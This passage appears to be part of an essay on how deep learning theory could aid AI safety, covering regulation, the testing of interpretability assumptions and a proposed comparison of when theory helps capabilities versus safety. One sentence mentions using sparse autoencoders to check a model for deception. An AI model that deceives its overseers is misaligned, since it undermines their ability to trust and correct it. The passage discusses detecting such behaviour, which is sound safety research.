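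Simon and colleagues think theory could improve safety in two main ways. Regulators can't easily control a technology that nobody can describe clearly, so a theory that identifies the important variables might help them write better rules. Researchers could also use theory to test the assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability. Both hopes are reasonable, but the second has more evidence behind it. Sparse coding theorists warned early on that dictionaries might not be unique, which matters to anyone who would use sparse autoencoders to check a model for deception.

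Some results benefit both capabilities and safety. The data-weighting method that Wang, Donoway and Murfet used to reduce a reward model's style bias also helped them trace a harmful side effect to its source in the training data. To compare the two benefits, researchers could take the same random sample of theory papers and record when each idea first improved a model and when it first helped someone detect or prevent a failure. If capabilities consistently benefit years earlier, funders who care about safety should not rely on general support for theory. They could instead pay for what safety researchers lack most, such as large collections of realistic networks with known mechanisms.
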